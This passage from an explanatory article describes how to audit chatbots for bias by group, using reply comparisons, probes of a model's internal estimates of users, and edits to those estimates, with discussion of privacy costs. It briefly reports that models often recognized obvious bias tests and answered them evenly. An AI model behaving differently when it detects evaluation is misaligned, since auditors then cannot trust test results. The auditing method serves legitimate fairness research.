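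A dashboard also relies on the user to check and correct the estimates. One participant pointed out that a poor person might be uncomfortable setting their own status to "low". Someone in a manic or delusional state may not recognize that an estimate is wrong, or may reject one that is right. If a probe detects only the user's wording, the dashboard may show an estimate that the chatbot never uses.

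### The costs of reading and editing estimates

Removing a model's estimate of a user attribute can remove useful protections as well as prejudice. Yan and colleagues warn that suppressing a model's age direction could stop it from recommending suitable films to children. They therefore present their ablation as a way to study causes, not as a feature ready for products. They also did not check whether a probe could still recover the attribute after the edit, so the model may have retained the information even if its recommendations no longer showed it. Someone could also add the same direction to make replies more stereotyped.

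Edits can damage a model's other abilities. In the hiring study, neutralizing race and gender lowered Gemma-3 12B's score on a general knowledge test by 3.7 percentage points, but Mistral Small 24B's by only 0.1. A developer would have to decide whether fairer results for some people justify a small loss of ability that affects everyone, and the answer may differ between models.

Privacy is a more serious objection. A probe that ran on every conversation would estimate attributes that users had never chosen to disclose, such as age, income or mental health. Seven of the 19 dashboard participants had privacy concerns, and some feared that companies would use the estimates for advertising. Five said it was uncomfortable to see the chatbot's estimates of them, although some people preferred visible estimates to hidden ones. Errors could also harm users, for example if a company stored a false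 estimate that someone was depressed.

Auditors can avoid much of this loss of privacy by running probes only on test conversations from consenting volunteers. A chatbot that has to recognize suicidal users must assess the people it is actually talking to. The loss of privacy is easier to justify in that case than for an income estimate that makes little difference to the advice.

### A combined audit

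An audit can start by testing the model's replies, which requires few resources, and examine activations only if those tests leave a question unanswered. Outsiders can test replies on any chatbot, but examining activations requires an open-weight model or the developer's cooperation.

To find gaps between groups, auditors compare the replies each group receives, scoring each reply by how well it serves the person who would receive it. They also need to know how small a gap they could detect. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five models that judged applicants for jobs and loans and ranked the urgency of emergency patients. The requests in each comparison differed only in the name, which suggested race and gender. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a statistically significant difference after correction.

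To check that their method could detect bias, the researchers added artificial differences to some of the rankings. They estimated an added difference of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not distinguish differences of 0.05 and 0.10 from zero. They also found that models usually recognized an obvious test. When applications were identical except for the name, the models ranked them all equally. Auditors should therefore use several formats and disguise some of the tests.

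The inquiry can end here if the auditors find no gap and have shown that they would have detected one large enough to matter. If they could not have detected a gap that large, the result is inconclusive and they need more data.

Auditors then compare users from different groups who discuss the same subjects in a similar style. In Vohra and Ravikiran's study, for example, rewording the instructions seemed to change the gap between Black and White applicants by 0.32 points when the two groups were judged on different applications. The change shrank to 0.01 when the applications were the same.

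If the gap disappears after matching, the auditors can usually stop, because the subject or wording is enough to explain it. The harm remains for groups that discuss certain subjects more often, so the developer should still address the effect of those subjects. But if the subject is a cue to who the user is, the auditors should also test the model's estimate of the user.

The auditors train a probe to predict what the model assumes about users, and compare it with a text classifier on conversations whose wording doesn't give the answer away. The classifier's performance is the probe's text floor. If the probe does no better, they stop looking for an internal cause for now. *How High Is 0.6?* stresses that this doesn't prove the model lacks a user model.

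If the probe passes, the auditors change the model's estimate of the user without changing the conversation. They set the estimate to a neutral value if they suspect a stereotyped reply, or to the correct value if they suspect a missed risk. They also try random edits of the same size and check for side effects. If the replies stay the same, or change just as much after random edits, the auditors have no evidence that the estimate affects the replies and should stop.

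After an internal edit, the auditors repeat the original comparison with the same groups and scoring, because a change in the replies is not necessarily an improvement. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests, adding realistic details about a company had raised the gap between Black and White candidates to 11 percentage points in Mistral Small 24B, despite instructions not to discriminate. When they repeated the comparison after the internal edit, the gaps were below 2.5 points across all the models and settings they tested.

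If neutralizing the estimate closes the gap and no other group gets worse replies, the auditors have found a cause and a possible remedy. If part of the gap remains, that part needs another explanation. If the gap widens, the estimate was reducing it, and the developer should leave the estimate in place.
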